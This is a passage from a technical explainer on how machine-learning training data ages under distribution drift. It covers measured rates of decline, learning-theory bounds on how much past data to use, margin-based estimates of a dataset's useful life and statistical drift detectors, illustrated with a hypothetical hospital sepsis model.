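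A simpler explanation for the difference between models is that a random forest, one of the four types tested, predicts by averaging answers from its training data, so it cannot predict a value higher than any in that data. If values grow slowly and steadily, its predictions may eventually fall too low, while a linear model can continue the trend. Vela and colleagues do establish that looking for obvious drift in the data is a poor way to predict which model will fail, or when.

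The plots also show patterns that an average rate would hide. For some models, the median error stayed low while the largest errors grew much larger, which is a serious problem if the safety requirement concerns the worst cases. Errors in some of the airport and patient data followed a yearly cycle, although the original data had no obvious seasonal pattern. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had errors that followed the seasons more closely and peaked higher than those of one trained on a full year. A short training window may keep the data recent but leave out most of the year.

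### When old data hold up

A newer dataset may be better than an old one even if the old one is still good enough. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, therefore measure two things separately: how an old model's score changes over time, and how much better a model trained on newer data would do. Their results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, include these scores out of 100:

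| Task and period | Old training data, first later test | Old training data, last test | Newer training data, last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Judging sentiment in Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Restoring capital letters in news, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Identifying a news article's section, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

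The sentiment model, trained on reviews from 2001–2003, scored higher on reviews from 2016–2018 than on those from 2004–2006. If the required score is 69, the old dataset was still valid after more than a decade, although training on reviews from 2013–2015 would have raised the score by five points. If the required score for the news section model is 80, its old training data had expired by the last test, while newer data would have passed.

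Equivalent size and Luu's slope both compare old data with current data, so they can show a loss for a dataset that still meets its requirement. Validity depends on whether the score meets that requirement. For the hospital's sepsis model, the first check is whether sensitivity is still at least 0.80. Whether new records could raise it to 0.92 is a separate question.

A test may become easier over time, so a rising score does not prove that the training data have improved with age. Twitter raised its limit on tweet length in late 2017, and the 2018 tweets were longer and named more people, places and organisations. RoBERTa's score for finding names changed little on tweets from 2015 to 2018, then jumped by about ten points on those from 2019. The jump occurred whichever year's tweets the model had trained on, so it looks more like a change in the test than a benefit of old labels.

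Pretraining, in which a language model first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text, greatly reduced the loss in performance. When Agarwal and Nenkova trained an older type of network without it, the score for identifying news sections fell from 59.7 to 48.0, about twice RoBERTa's loss. The score for finding names fell from 21.8 to 10.1, while RoBERTa's rose. Liu and Ritter's comparison of old and new name taggers also suggests that pretraining reduces such losses.

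Agarwal and Nenkova chose tasks in which the correct label does not depend on the date. For example, a complaint about a broken kettle is as negative now as it was in 2003. Their results are encouraging for cases when vocabulary or subject matter changes, but they provide little evidence about how the sepsis model will perform after the hospital changes its definition of the disease.

### Clinical records and the meaning of a half-life

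Hospital practice can change quickly. For models that predict which tests, drugs and other care doctors will order for inpatients, one month of recent records can be more useful than a year of old ones. For orders placed in 2013, models trained on one month of 2012 data reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.88 for models trained on twelve months of 2009 data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recall, the share of actual orders that the model suggested, was 52% with the 2012 data and 43% with the 2009 data.

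Adding the older years to the recent data did not help when all records were weighted equally. It helped only when a record's weight halved about every four months, so that a one-year-old record counted an eighth as much as a new one and a three-year-old record about a five-hundredth as much.

This four-month half-life is often the shortest that could be quoted for training data. It describes how quickly old records should lose influence when newer ones are available, not how soon the data expire. With no newer records, the 2009 data still gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the standard order lists written by experts. Data about three years old were therefore still valid if the requirement was to beat those lists.

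A rough conversion to equivalent dataset size gives only an upper limit on the half-life. Twelve months of 2009 data were less useful than one month of 2012 data, so if each month held a similar number of records, the data were less than one twelfth as effective after about three years. If the decline was exponential, the half-life was less than about ten months. The same records suggest a half-life of four months as a rule for weighting.

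### The text behind language models

A fine-tuned language model depends on both its pretraining text and its labelled examples, and either can go out of date. Agarwal and Nenkova could not fully separate the two effects, because RoBERTa's pretraining text overlapped in time with their test data. They recommended that future work pretrain the same model on text from different periods.

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues rebuilt C4, a widely used collection of web pages, from snapshots of the web taken in different years. They pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the different versions and fine-tuned them on five of Luu's tasks. Scores were lower when the test data came from before or after the pretraining text, and even substantial fine-tuning did not close the gap. When a new model beats an old one on a recent test, part of its advantage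 may therefore come from more recent pretraining text.

Extra pretraining on recent text does not make up for old labels either. When Luu and colleagues added pretraining on 2020 tweets to the party model with 2015 labels, its score on the 2020 test rose only from 48.4 to 50.8. With new labels and no extra pretraining, the model scored 78.0.

In another task, a model trained on labeled computer science abstracts from 1980–1999 classified terms in abstracts from 2010–2016. Extra pretraining on recent papers raised its score from 57.2 to 66.8, while papers from 1980–1999 raised it to 66.4. Nearly all the gain therefore came from pretraining on more scientific text, and using recent papers added only 0.4 points.

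As the first section described, Liu and Ritter's tagger did gain from newer pretraining text, probably because the old labels in their experiment were still correct. A model can learn from newer text that an unfamiliar word is somebody's name, but it cannot learn which party now uses a particular slogan unless the text also identifies the party.

General-purpose language models also become outdated. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models on text published after the models' release. They measured bits per character, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Performance was stable on Wikipedia articles but gradually worsened on BBC news.

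New Wikipedia articles are often about old subjects. Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify about 500 texts from Wikipedia and the BBC. It labelled about 98% of the Wikipedia texts as historical and about 92% of the BBC texts as recent. A recent publication date is therefore not enough to make a test set current, and testing only on Wikipedia would overstate how well a model handles news.

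Research preprints, by contrast, suddenly became easier for the models to predict around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people had begun to write more like ChatGPT, whose use was at a peak. The timing fits this explanation but does not rule out others. If Zhu and colleagues are right, language models had changed how people write, which made the models' training data look less out of date.

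It is unclear whether larger models age faster. Longpre and colleagues found that age had a stronger effect on their 1.5-billion-parameter models than on their 20-million-parameter ones, and Zhu and colleagues report that larger models declined faster on Wikipedia. But when Agarwal and Nenkova compared two sizes of RoBERTa on identifying news sections, the larger one lost 6.0 points and the smaller one 7.6. All these models are several generations old, so their results are better evidence that pretraining text can age than of how fast it ages in current systems.

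### Why a half-life does not carry over

A half-life measured on one task can overestimate how much value a dataset keeps for another. In Luu's experiment, a model trained on tweets from 2015 to identify politicians' parties scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about what random guessing would achieve, so the dataset had almost no value left for this task. A developer who had no measurements for the task and borrowed the half-life of 4.6 years from Reddit's politics forum would have expected the dataset to keep about 47% of its value after five years.

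Both figures concern political text from overlapping years. But predicting the next word depends largely on grammar and common phrases, which change slowly, whereas identifying a party depends on what politicians are arguing about at the time. Rates can also differ widely between tasks on the same platform. On Twitter, scores for classifying names as people, places or organisations fell by 0.96 points a year, about an eighth of the loss on the party task.

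Even for the same task, a half-life may not apply to a dataset of another size either. In the shop example, the same change in customers' behaviour left 10 old records with 69% of their value and 1,000 with 2.3%. Valavi and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, replacing old data with more relevant data brings a larger proportional gain for larger datasets. Their Reddit half-lives apply to 100 MB of text and a small GPT-2, and the half-life would probably be shorter for a company with a thousand times as much text.

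A replay can also miss how adversaries respond to a model. In spam detection, an example that Agarwal and Nenkova mention, an archive of old spam shows how spammers responded to the filters of the time, but not how they will respond to a new one.

The rates below are therefore useful mainly as evidence of how much ageing can vary and as examples of measurements developers could repeat on their own records.

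| Field | Measure | Rate | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit text, all topics, 2006–2018 | Equivalent dataset size | Half the value lost in 7–8 years | Small GPT-2 and 100 MB of text; noisy for fresh data |
| Reddit text by topic | Half-life from a fitted exponential curve | 2.8 years for hockey, over 100 for history | Hides sudden drops; longest figures go far beyond the archive |
| Party of a politician from tweets, 2015–2020 | Temporal degradation slope | 7.72 F1 points a year | Averages both directions of time; balance of parties reversed |
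| Star ratings of Yelp reviews, 2013–2019 | Temporal degradation slope | 0.26 F1 points a year | Very weak trend |
| Flight delays, share prices, outpatient delays and weather | Relative error against model age | Degradation in 91% of 128 pairs | No stated threshold; 26 of 32 datasets cover airports or shares |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | Change in an old model's score | Rose from 69.9 to 73.9 | Correct labels do not depend on the date |
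| Sections of news articles, 1987–2004 | Change in an old model's score | Fell from 84.2 to 78.2 | Pretraining text overlaps with the test years |
| Hospital orders, 2009–2013 | Best weighting of old records | Weight halves about every 4 months | A rule for combining data, not a date of expiry |
| BBC news after a language model's release | Bits per character | Gradual worsening | Counts age from release, although pretraining text is older |

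## Estimating a dataset's useful life from the rate of change

Half-lives carry over poorly from one task to another, so a developer with no measurements might try to calculate how long a dataset will last. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how models trained on a sample perform on new cases, can put an upper bound on the error of a model trained on old data. It also shows how much past data to use when the data distribution changes at a given rate. The bounds are usually too loose to predict when a dataset will stop being valid, but they show which quantities matter and which ones a developer cannot observe without new labels.

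### What limits the error on current data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study models that learn from one body of data, the source, and then have to work on another, the target. For an ageing dataset, the source is the period of data collection and the target is the present. For models that answer yes or no, they prove that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + joint error

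A further term covers the uncertainty in estimating the distance from samples, and it shrinks as the samples grow.

Source error is the share of cases from the old period that the model gets wrong. Developers can estimate it from the old test set.

The distance compares only the inputs. Two models of the same type, such as two linear classifiers, may disagree on one share of the old inputs and a different share of the current ones. The distance is twice the largest gap between these shares across all pairs of such models. Developers can approximate it without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from current ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the inputs have probably changed little in ways that matter to models of that type. However, Ben-David and colleagues point out that their version of this method can underestimate the distance, and a guarantee requires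 an estimate that is never too low.

Joint error is the lowest total of old and current error that any single model of the chosen type can achieve. It is small if one rule works well in both periods, and concept shift makes it larger. Calculating it requires correct labels for current cases. Ben-David and colleagues observe that a developer with enough current labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt an old model. In their experiment, which classified product reviews as positive or negative, they assumed that joint error was negligible. This was reasonable because people praise books and saucepans in many of the same words.

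The assumption would be wrong for the hospital's sepsis model. Suppose 5% of patients have sepsis under the old definition, and the new one adds 16 cases for every 100. The correct answer then changes for 0.8% of all patients. The distance is zero because the patients' records look the same as before. But no model's predictions can match both definitions for that 0.8%, so the joint error is at least 0.008. An engineer who monitored only the records would miss the change.

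The model's sensitivity falls from 0.88 to 0.80, but its overall error rises by only about 0.3 percentage points. Even 0.008 seems harmless because the bound counts errors among all patients.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) criticises the joint error because it is usually intractable to compute and leads to very loose bounds. Its bound instead uses the average difference between the old and current correct answers, which is exactly 0.008 in the hospital example. This is easier to interpret but still requires current labels.

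Such bounds rarely give useful numbers. When Ben-David and colleagues used reviews of books or DVDs to classify reviews of clothing, the distance term alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz, 2023) evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found all of them vacuous, meaning too high to rule out any error rate.

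The bound was more useful for deciding how to combine old and new data. In the review experiment, as the researchers varied the weight on each, the bound's curve had much the same shape as the measured error. The bound also implies that old data, however much there is, stop being worth using once a developer has more than d/A² current labeled examples, where d is the model's complexity and A is the combined effect of distance and joint error. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values close to those in the experiment, this threshold is about 3,130 examples. If A were a tenth as large, it would be about 313,000.

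### Too little data or data that are too old

Ben-David's bound treats the old data as a single block. When change is gradual, a developer can choose how far back to go. The window has to be long enough to contain enough examples to learn from, but extending it adds older examples that no longer reflect current conditions.

Let n be the number of most recent labelled examples in the training set. Let d be the model's complexity, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that models of that type can label in every possible way. Let D be the most that the distribution can change from one example to the next. Ignoring constants, the error from having too little data is about √(d/n), so four times as many examples halve it. The oldest example comes from a distribution that can be up to nD away from the present one, so the error from old data is at most about nD. Together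 they give

excess error ≈ √(d/n) + nD

Excess error is how much worse the trained model does on current cases than the best model of the same type. To find the best n, set the derivative to zero:

−½ √d × n^(−3/2) + D = 0

n = (d/(4D²))^(1/3)

For example, if d = 10 and D = 10^(−6), a change of at most one part in a million per example, the best n is about 13,600. At 1,000 examples a day, that is about two weeks of data.

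| Training window | Error from too little data | Error from old data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 1 week | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| 2 weeks | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 30 days | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| 100 days | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

The total excess error changes little for windows between one week and one month, so a developer does not need to find the exact best window. If drift is 100 times slower, the best window is about 21 times longer, or roughly ten months, and the excess error falls to about 0.009.

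D measures drift per example rather than per day, so it would halve if the hospital's data arrived twice as fast while the world changed at the same speed. The best window would then contain 59% more examples but cover 10.8 days instead of 13.6. This fits Valavi and colleagues' earlier finding that old data lose a larger share of their value when the dataset is large.

The formula shows how the window scales but does not predict its length. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) derives the same expression with its constants, which must add up to 1 to match the simple version. If they added up to 10, the two-week window would become nine weeks. The error also depends on the model's complexity. For the linear review classifier, with d = 1,601, the same drift gives an excess error of about 0.22 even at the best window, and neural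 networks are usually far more complex.

### How the theory measures drift

Earlier work established that the lowest achievable excess error grows with the cube root of dD. Mohri and Muñoz Medina credit Long with showing that a learner can achieve this rate, and Barve and Long with proving that no learner can improve on it in general. But those results rely on a measure of drift that compares whole distributions, which can exaggerate the drift badly. Suppose the hospital's patient numbers began with 24 last year and begin with 25 this year. No old record could occur today, so the two distributions are as far apart as possible, even if the model doesn't use the patient number.

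Mohri and Muñoz Medina instead use discrepancy, the largest difference in error between the two distributions for any model of the chosen type. The change in patient numbering doesn't increase the discrepancy if none of the models use patient numbers.

The best window can be much shorter if every label is correct. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies this case when the input distribution stays fixed and the correct answers slowly change. The error from too little data then falls roughly as d/n instead of √(d/n), and minimising d/n + nD gives a window of √(d/D). With the same d and D as before, the window is about 3,200 examples, or three days, and the excess error is about 0.006.

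Clinicians sometimes disagree about who has sepsis, so a hospital cannot count on perfect labels. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, consider labels that are each wrong with some probability below one half. In principle, a learner can still achieve an excess error that grows with the square root of the drift, but their computationally efficient algorithm for linear classifiers achieves only the cube root. They give evidence, based on an unproved conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can do better. When D = 10^(−6), their algorithm collects about 276,000 examples before each update, some 20 times the window in the table. As drift slows, both figures grow at nearly the same rate, but a developer who took either as a prediction could be wrong by months.

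### When nobody knows the rate of drift

Developers rarely know D, so some choose a fixed window. In a test on loan defaults, *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a three-year window, so the model for 2015 trains on loans issued from 2012 to 2014.

Hanneke and colleagues developed a method that uses the data to choose how many past examples to include. If labels are always correct and nothing has changed, at least one model of the right type fits every past example. The method therefore looks for the longest recent stretch on which some model of that type makes few mistakes. It can handle drift that speeds up, slows down or includes occasional large jumps, but it relies on correct labels, because otherwise a mistake might come from a wrong label instead of drift.

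Mazzetto and Upfal removed that restriction in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023). Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example and compares it with one twice as long. If the difference is small enough to be sampling noise, the algorithm accepts the longer window and repeats the comparison. Otherwise, it stops.

For yes-or-no models, the comparison takes one round of training. The algorithm reverses the labels in the newer half of the data and trains a model on both halves. If nothing has changed, the reversed labels contradict the original ones, and the model gets about half of all the labels wrong. If it does clearly better, its error rate on the original labels differs between the two halves, which is evidence of drift.

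Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the error the best window would guarantee, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. They also give an example in which drift never accumulates. The correct answers in two narrow ranges of inputs keep switching back and forth, so each step changes the distribution by D, but the current distribution is never more than D away from any past one. A developer using the window formula would needlessly discard most of the data, whereas the adaptive method can use all of it.

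The algorithm has more trouble with seasonal change because it only considers unbroken windows that end today and stops at the first clear difference. In January, it would probably stop somewhere in the autumn and never reach last winter's records, which might be the most useful ones. It can also require a lot of computation, since finding the best-fitting model exactly is hard for many model types. Finally, it relies on a worst-case estimate of sampling error. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) replaces this with an estimate based on the data, for the simpler task of estimating how often each outcome occurs.

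Two papers from 2025 avoid a hard cut-off. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses wavelets, which break a series into patterns of different lengths so that an algorithm can shrink or remove those that look like noise. This can help when the average age of a hospital's patients rises steadily, because an average over any past window lags behind the present, while a few wavelets can describe the trend. Its method for training classifiers also needs only one full round of training, while the number of rounds in Mazzetto and Upfal's method grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

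Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, give each past period its own weight. In their model, pooling all the data is best when sampling error dominates. When drift dominates, it may be best to rely mainly on the latest period or to reduce the weights exponentially with age, depending on how the shifts are related over time. Researchers who halved the weight of hospital records every four months used exponential weights. However, Jeong and colleagues assume that the shifts are the sum of many small random changes that remain after the developer has accounted for trends and seasons. Their model therefore does not describe a single deliberate change, such as a new definition of sepsis.

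All these methods choose data for a model that will work now or at the next step. A validity period has to cover the months or years after training stops, and past data can support an estimate of it only if the future resembles the past. Some earlier work could estimate the error from drift because it assumed that the near future would differ negligibly from the recent past. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) instead keeps a separate drift term for the aspects of the process that nobody can know.

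*Beyond Discrepancy* (2026) adds that discrepancy gives only an upper limit on how much the best model changes. Suppose the hospital buys a less precise laboratory analyser, which makes sepsis harder to recognise. Every model's error may rise, making the discrepancy large, while the best model stays the same. Retraining would then gain nothing, although the model's sensitivity could still fall below what the hospital requires.

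### Dividing the margin by the yearly loss

A developer with dated test results can use a much simpler estimate. If the deployed model loses the same amount of performance every year, then

years remaining = margin / yearly loss

If the sepsis model loses 0.02 a year, its margin of 0.08 lasts four years. The 0.02 is made up, and the rates of loss measured in other fields vary too much to replace it.

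Dividing the error margin by the slope gives a guaranteed minimum life when the slope is a true maximum. The discrepancy, D, is such a maximum because, by definition, the error of a fixed model of the chosen type cannot rise by more than D with each new example. In the worked example, D = 10^(−6) and 1,000 examples arrive each day, so the error rate can rise by at most 0.001 a day, and a margin of 0.08 would last at least 80 days. If the slope is an average of past losses, as the hospital's would be, the result is only a forecast, and the margin may run out earlier.

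The slope must measure how fast the old model's own score on current cases falls. Luu and colleagues' slopes compare the old model with models trained on newer data, so they leave out any loss that new data would not repair. Their 2015 party model lost 8.6 points a year in total, but only about 5.9 relative to newer training data. A developer who used the smaller figure would expect the margin to last almost 50% longer than it really would.

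The four years also start from when the test cases occurred rather than when the hospital installs the model. The sepsis test records date from 2022–2024, so their average date is about mid-2023. If the loss is 0.02 a year, half the margin was already gone for a hospital that installed the model in mid-2025.

The estimate is very sensitive to how the loss happens:

| Assumed loss of sensitivity | Time until it reaches 0.80 |
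|---|---|
| 0.02 every year | 4 years |
| 0.02 every year, plus a sudden loss of 0.05 after one year | 1.5 years |
| 0.02 in the first year, then 0.01 more each year than the year before | 2.75 years |
| 0.034 every year | 2.4 years |
| 0.006 every year | 13 years |

A sudden change is the most serious problem because the past slope may show no sign of it. The new sepsis definition uses up the whole margin on the day the hospital adopts it. If changes that large had a 10% chance of occurring each year, independently of earlier years, the chance of at least one in four years would be about 34%. A developer could add that risk to the calculation, but would have to estimate the 10% from something other than the slope.

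Acceleration is easier to miss. A model that loses 0.02 in its first year appears exactly on course to last four years. In the table's accelerating case, its sensitivity falls below the requirement during the third year and is 0.74 by the end of the fourth. Two test results always fit a straight line, so the hospital would need at least three to see any curve, and random variation could easily hide it.

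Even if the loss is steady, the hospital has to estimate it from a limited number of patients. Suppose it labels 200 sepsis cases in each of five yearly tests. Each measured sensitivity has a standard error of about 0.023, and the slope of a straight line fitted to all five has a standard error of about 0.007. If the estimated loss is 0.02 a year, the 95% range runs from about 0.006 to 0.034, which gives the last two rows of the table. After four years of testing, the hospital's estimate of how long its margin would have lasted would still range from 2.4 to 13 years.

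The margin is uncertain too. If the original sensitivity of 0.88 was measured on 200 sepsis cases, the true margin could plausibly be from 0.035 to 0.125. At a loss of 0.02 a year, the dataset's useful life would be between 1.75 and 6.25 years.

Enlarging each test with older cases brings back the problem of choosing a window, because results from two years ago may no longer describe the model's performance. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) develops an adaptive window that combines current and past cases to estimate a model's present error without assuming a known rate of drift. This method makes better use of scarce labels, but the hospital would still need many. Five yearly tests would each need roughly 1,700 labelled sepsis cases to narrow the estimated slope to between 0.015 and 0.025, and the estimated life to between about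 3.2 and 5.3 years.

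## Detecting changes in the incoming data

The hospital can get unlabelled records far more easily than the labelled sepsis cases it would need to measure a yearly loss of sensitivity. Every patient's age, temperature and blood pressure are on file within hours of admission, whereas clinicians may take days to confirm the diagnosis. A drift detector compares new records with older ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. This is fast and takes little work, but it only detects changes in the inputs, which may not affect the model's performance.

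### One monitoring cycle

The hospital first chooses a reference sample of older records to compare with new ones. The natural choice is the 2022–2024 test set, because the measured sensitivity of 0.88 applies to patients like those. If admissions vary with the season, the hospital should compare this January's patients with those of earlier Januaries. A rolling reference, such as the month before last, is more convenient but can hide slow drift. If the average age rises by 0.05 years a month, neighbouring months look alike, but after five years the average patient is three years older.

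The next step is to summarise the inputs. Age can be used as it is, but an X-ray has many thousands of pixels, so engineers usually reduce each image to a short list of numbers. They do this with an autoencoder (a neural network that learns to compress images) or use the outputs of the deployed model itself. The detector cannot find a change that the summary leaves out.

The hospital then compares the two samples and investigates if the result exceeds an alarm threshold. The cause may be trivial, such as a laboratory that has started reporting in different units. Banks face a similar problem with credit scorecards, which are models that estimate a borrower's chance of defaulting. A scorecard may count recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new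 lender that checks every potential customer for marketing purposes. The checks add an enquiry to everyone's file without making anyone more likely to default.

### Four ways to compare old and new data

Banks most often use the population stability index (PSI). They divide customers into groups, for example by income, and calculate

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the share of reference records in group j and Pⱼ is the share of new records. Suppose 75% of the hospital's reference patients were under 75 and 25% were older, and the shares are now 60% and 40%. Then

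PSI = (0.60 − 0.75) ln(0.60/0.75) + (0.40 − 0.25) ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.033 + 0.071 = 0.104

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. This result barely counts as a small change. The table compares the PSI with the sepsis model's sensitivity, assuming that sepsis is equally common in both age groups.

| Situation | PSI for age | Sensitivity |
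|---|---|---|
| 25% of patients are 75 or older, as in the reference | 0 | 0.88 |
| 40% are 75 or older | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 49% are 75 or older | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 75% are 75 or older | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Same patients, broader definition of sepsis | 0 | 0.80 |

The customary cut-offs are unrelated to how much change a particular model can tolerate. The index reaches 0.25 when the model has used only half its margin, and it stays at zero when the new definition uses up all of it.

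Fixed cut-offs for the population stability index (PSI) ignore sample size. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, the PSI multiplied by the number of new records roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, so its random variation shrinks as the new sample grows. With ten groups, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.17 in 5% of samples of 100 patients, and above 0.0017 in 5% of samples of 10,000. A hospital that applied the 0.1 cut-off to 100 patients a week would exceed it in about a third of weeks even if nothing had changed. The PSI is infinite if a group is empty in one sample but not in the other.

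The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no groups. Let F(x) be the share of records with a value of x or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

D = maxₓ |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

With 1,000 records in each sample, D must exceed about 0.061 to be significant at the 5% level. The test handles one measurement at a time. A hospital with 20 measurements can run 20 tests and divide the 5% threshold by 20 (a Bonferroni correction), but it could still miss a change in how measurements combine. For example, fever and low blood pressure might each be as common as before but now occur in the same patients.

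Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It starts from a similarity score k, often k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both samples come from the same distribution, an old record resembles new records as much as it resembles other old ones, and MMD² is close to zero. A permutation test sets the threshold by shuffling the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculating MMD² each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

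Developers can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, as Ben-David and colleagues did to approximate their distance. They train it on half of the records and test it on the other half. On 100 held-out records, guessing gets 59 or more right less than 5% of the time, so a score of 59 would be evidence of a shift. On 10,000 records, 5,083 correct answers would be enough. Staff can then investigate the records that the classifier most confidently labels as new.

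### Testing every day

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. A hospital that runs one every day should therefore expect about 18 false alarms a year (0.05 × 365) if the data never shifts. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first two weeks is 51%.

Testing each day's data at the 0.014% level keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%. But such a strict test misses moderate shifts, and it treats each day separately. Ten slightly unusual days in a row are strong evidence of change even if no single day is remarkable, and sequential methods accumulate this evidence.

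CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954 and comes from industrial quality control. To detect a rise in patients' average age, the hospital calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

where xₜ is today's average age, μ is the reference average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, and the hospital raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. Suppose the daily average normally varies with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the hospital wants to detect a rise of 2 years. It might set k at 1 year and h at 10. If the first three daily averages are 3, 0 and 4 years above the reference, the sum goes to 2, then 1, then 4.

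With these settings, a standard approximation gives an average of about 940 days between false alarms and about 10 days to detect a 2-year rise. A daily one-sided test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm every 20 days on average. When the distributions before and after the change are known, no method has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same average time to a false alarm. The figures assume independent, normally distributed daily averages with a known mean. An influenza outbreak that raises the average age for a week would break the independence assumption.

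ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, does not need the hospital to specify a reference average or the size of shift to look for. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, such as whether each patient is 75 or older. After each new value, it tries the possible ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than

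ε = √[(1/2)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)]

it drops old values from the window and signals a change. Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the chosen error rate. With 500 patients in each part and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.15. A rise in the share of older patients from 25% to just over 40% would therefore trigger it.

If the true average has stayed constant, the chance that ADWIN wrongly shrinks the window at a given step is at most δ. If the true averages of two parts of the window differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, this second guarantee covers only differences of more than 30 percentage points, although ADWIN may also detect smaller ones. The limit on false alarms applies to each step separately, so it does not cap their number over a year.

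### Betting against no change

Conformal test martingales can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a series of bets by a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1.

When a patient arrives, the detector scores how unusual the record is, for example by its distance from the most similar earlier record. It then calculates p, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but it tends to be low if new patients are unusual.

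Before seeing p, the gambler chooses a bet ε of −1, 0 or 1 based on earlier results. The wealth is then multiplied by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). With no shift, this factor averages 1, so no strategy makes money on average. With ε = −1, a p of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and 14 such results in a row take it from 1 to about 111. If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so an alarm threshold of 100 gives at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the life of the system.

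Such a strict guarantee delays detection. A version called Shiryaev–Roberts in effect starts a new gambler at every observation and raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches c. It will eventually raise a false alarm, but on average this takes at least c observations. Prinster and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets, limiting the strict one to a 1% lifetime chance of a false alarm and setting Shiryaev–Roberts to average at least 20,000 observations between false alarms. Shiryaev–Roberts reduced the average detection delays from 116, 190 and 173 observations to 102, 156 and 143. In these tests the scores measured the model's errors, so the detector needed the correct answers.

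Standard conformal martingales have another weakness. Each new record joins the reference set, so after a shift the shifted records make later ones look normal. Keeping the reference fixed avoids this, but the p-values are then no longer independent. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, solve this by calculating the dependence exactly. A reference sample of n records creates n + 1 gaps into which a new value can fall. If nothing has changed, the probability that the next value, number t, falls into a particular gap is

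(1 + number of earlier new values in that gap) / (n + t)

With three reference records, each of the four gaps starts with a probability of 1/4. If the first new value falls in the top gap, that gap's probability rises to 2/5, because the gap is probably wide. The gambler bets against these adjusted probabilities, which restores the lifetime limit on false alarms.

With 20 clean reference photographs and a stream of badly corrupted ones, the method needed 28 images to detect the shift 80% of the time, compared with 176 for the standard martingale. With 50 reference photographs, the method needed 20 images and the martingale 40. In theory, the delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the signal, so a shift half as strong takes about four times as long to detect.

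However, the gambler must bet on the right kind of change. In simulations where values became more spread out but kept the same centre, the version of the test that looks for higher or lower values almost never raised an alarm within 1,000 observations, while a version designed for changes in spread nearly always did. A small reference sample also limits the chance of detecting a change, however much new data arrives. Kuang and Xia derive an upper bound on this chance for methods that keep false alarms to 5% for every possible distribution. If a normally distributed measurement moves by half a standard deviation and the reference has 20 records, no such method has more than a 72% chance of ever detecting the change. With 100 reference records, the bound is above 99.9%.

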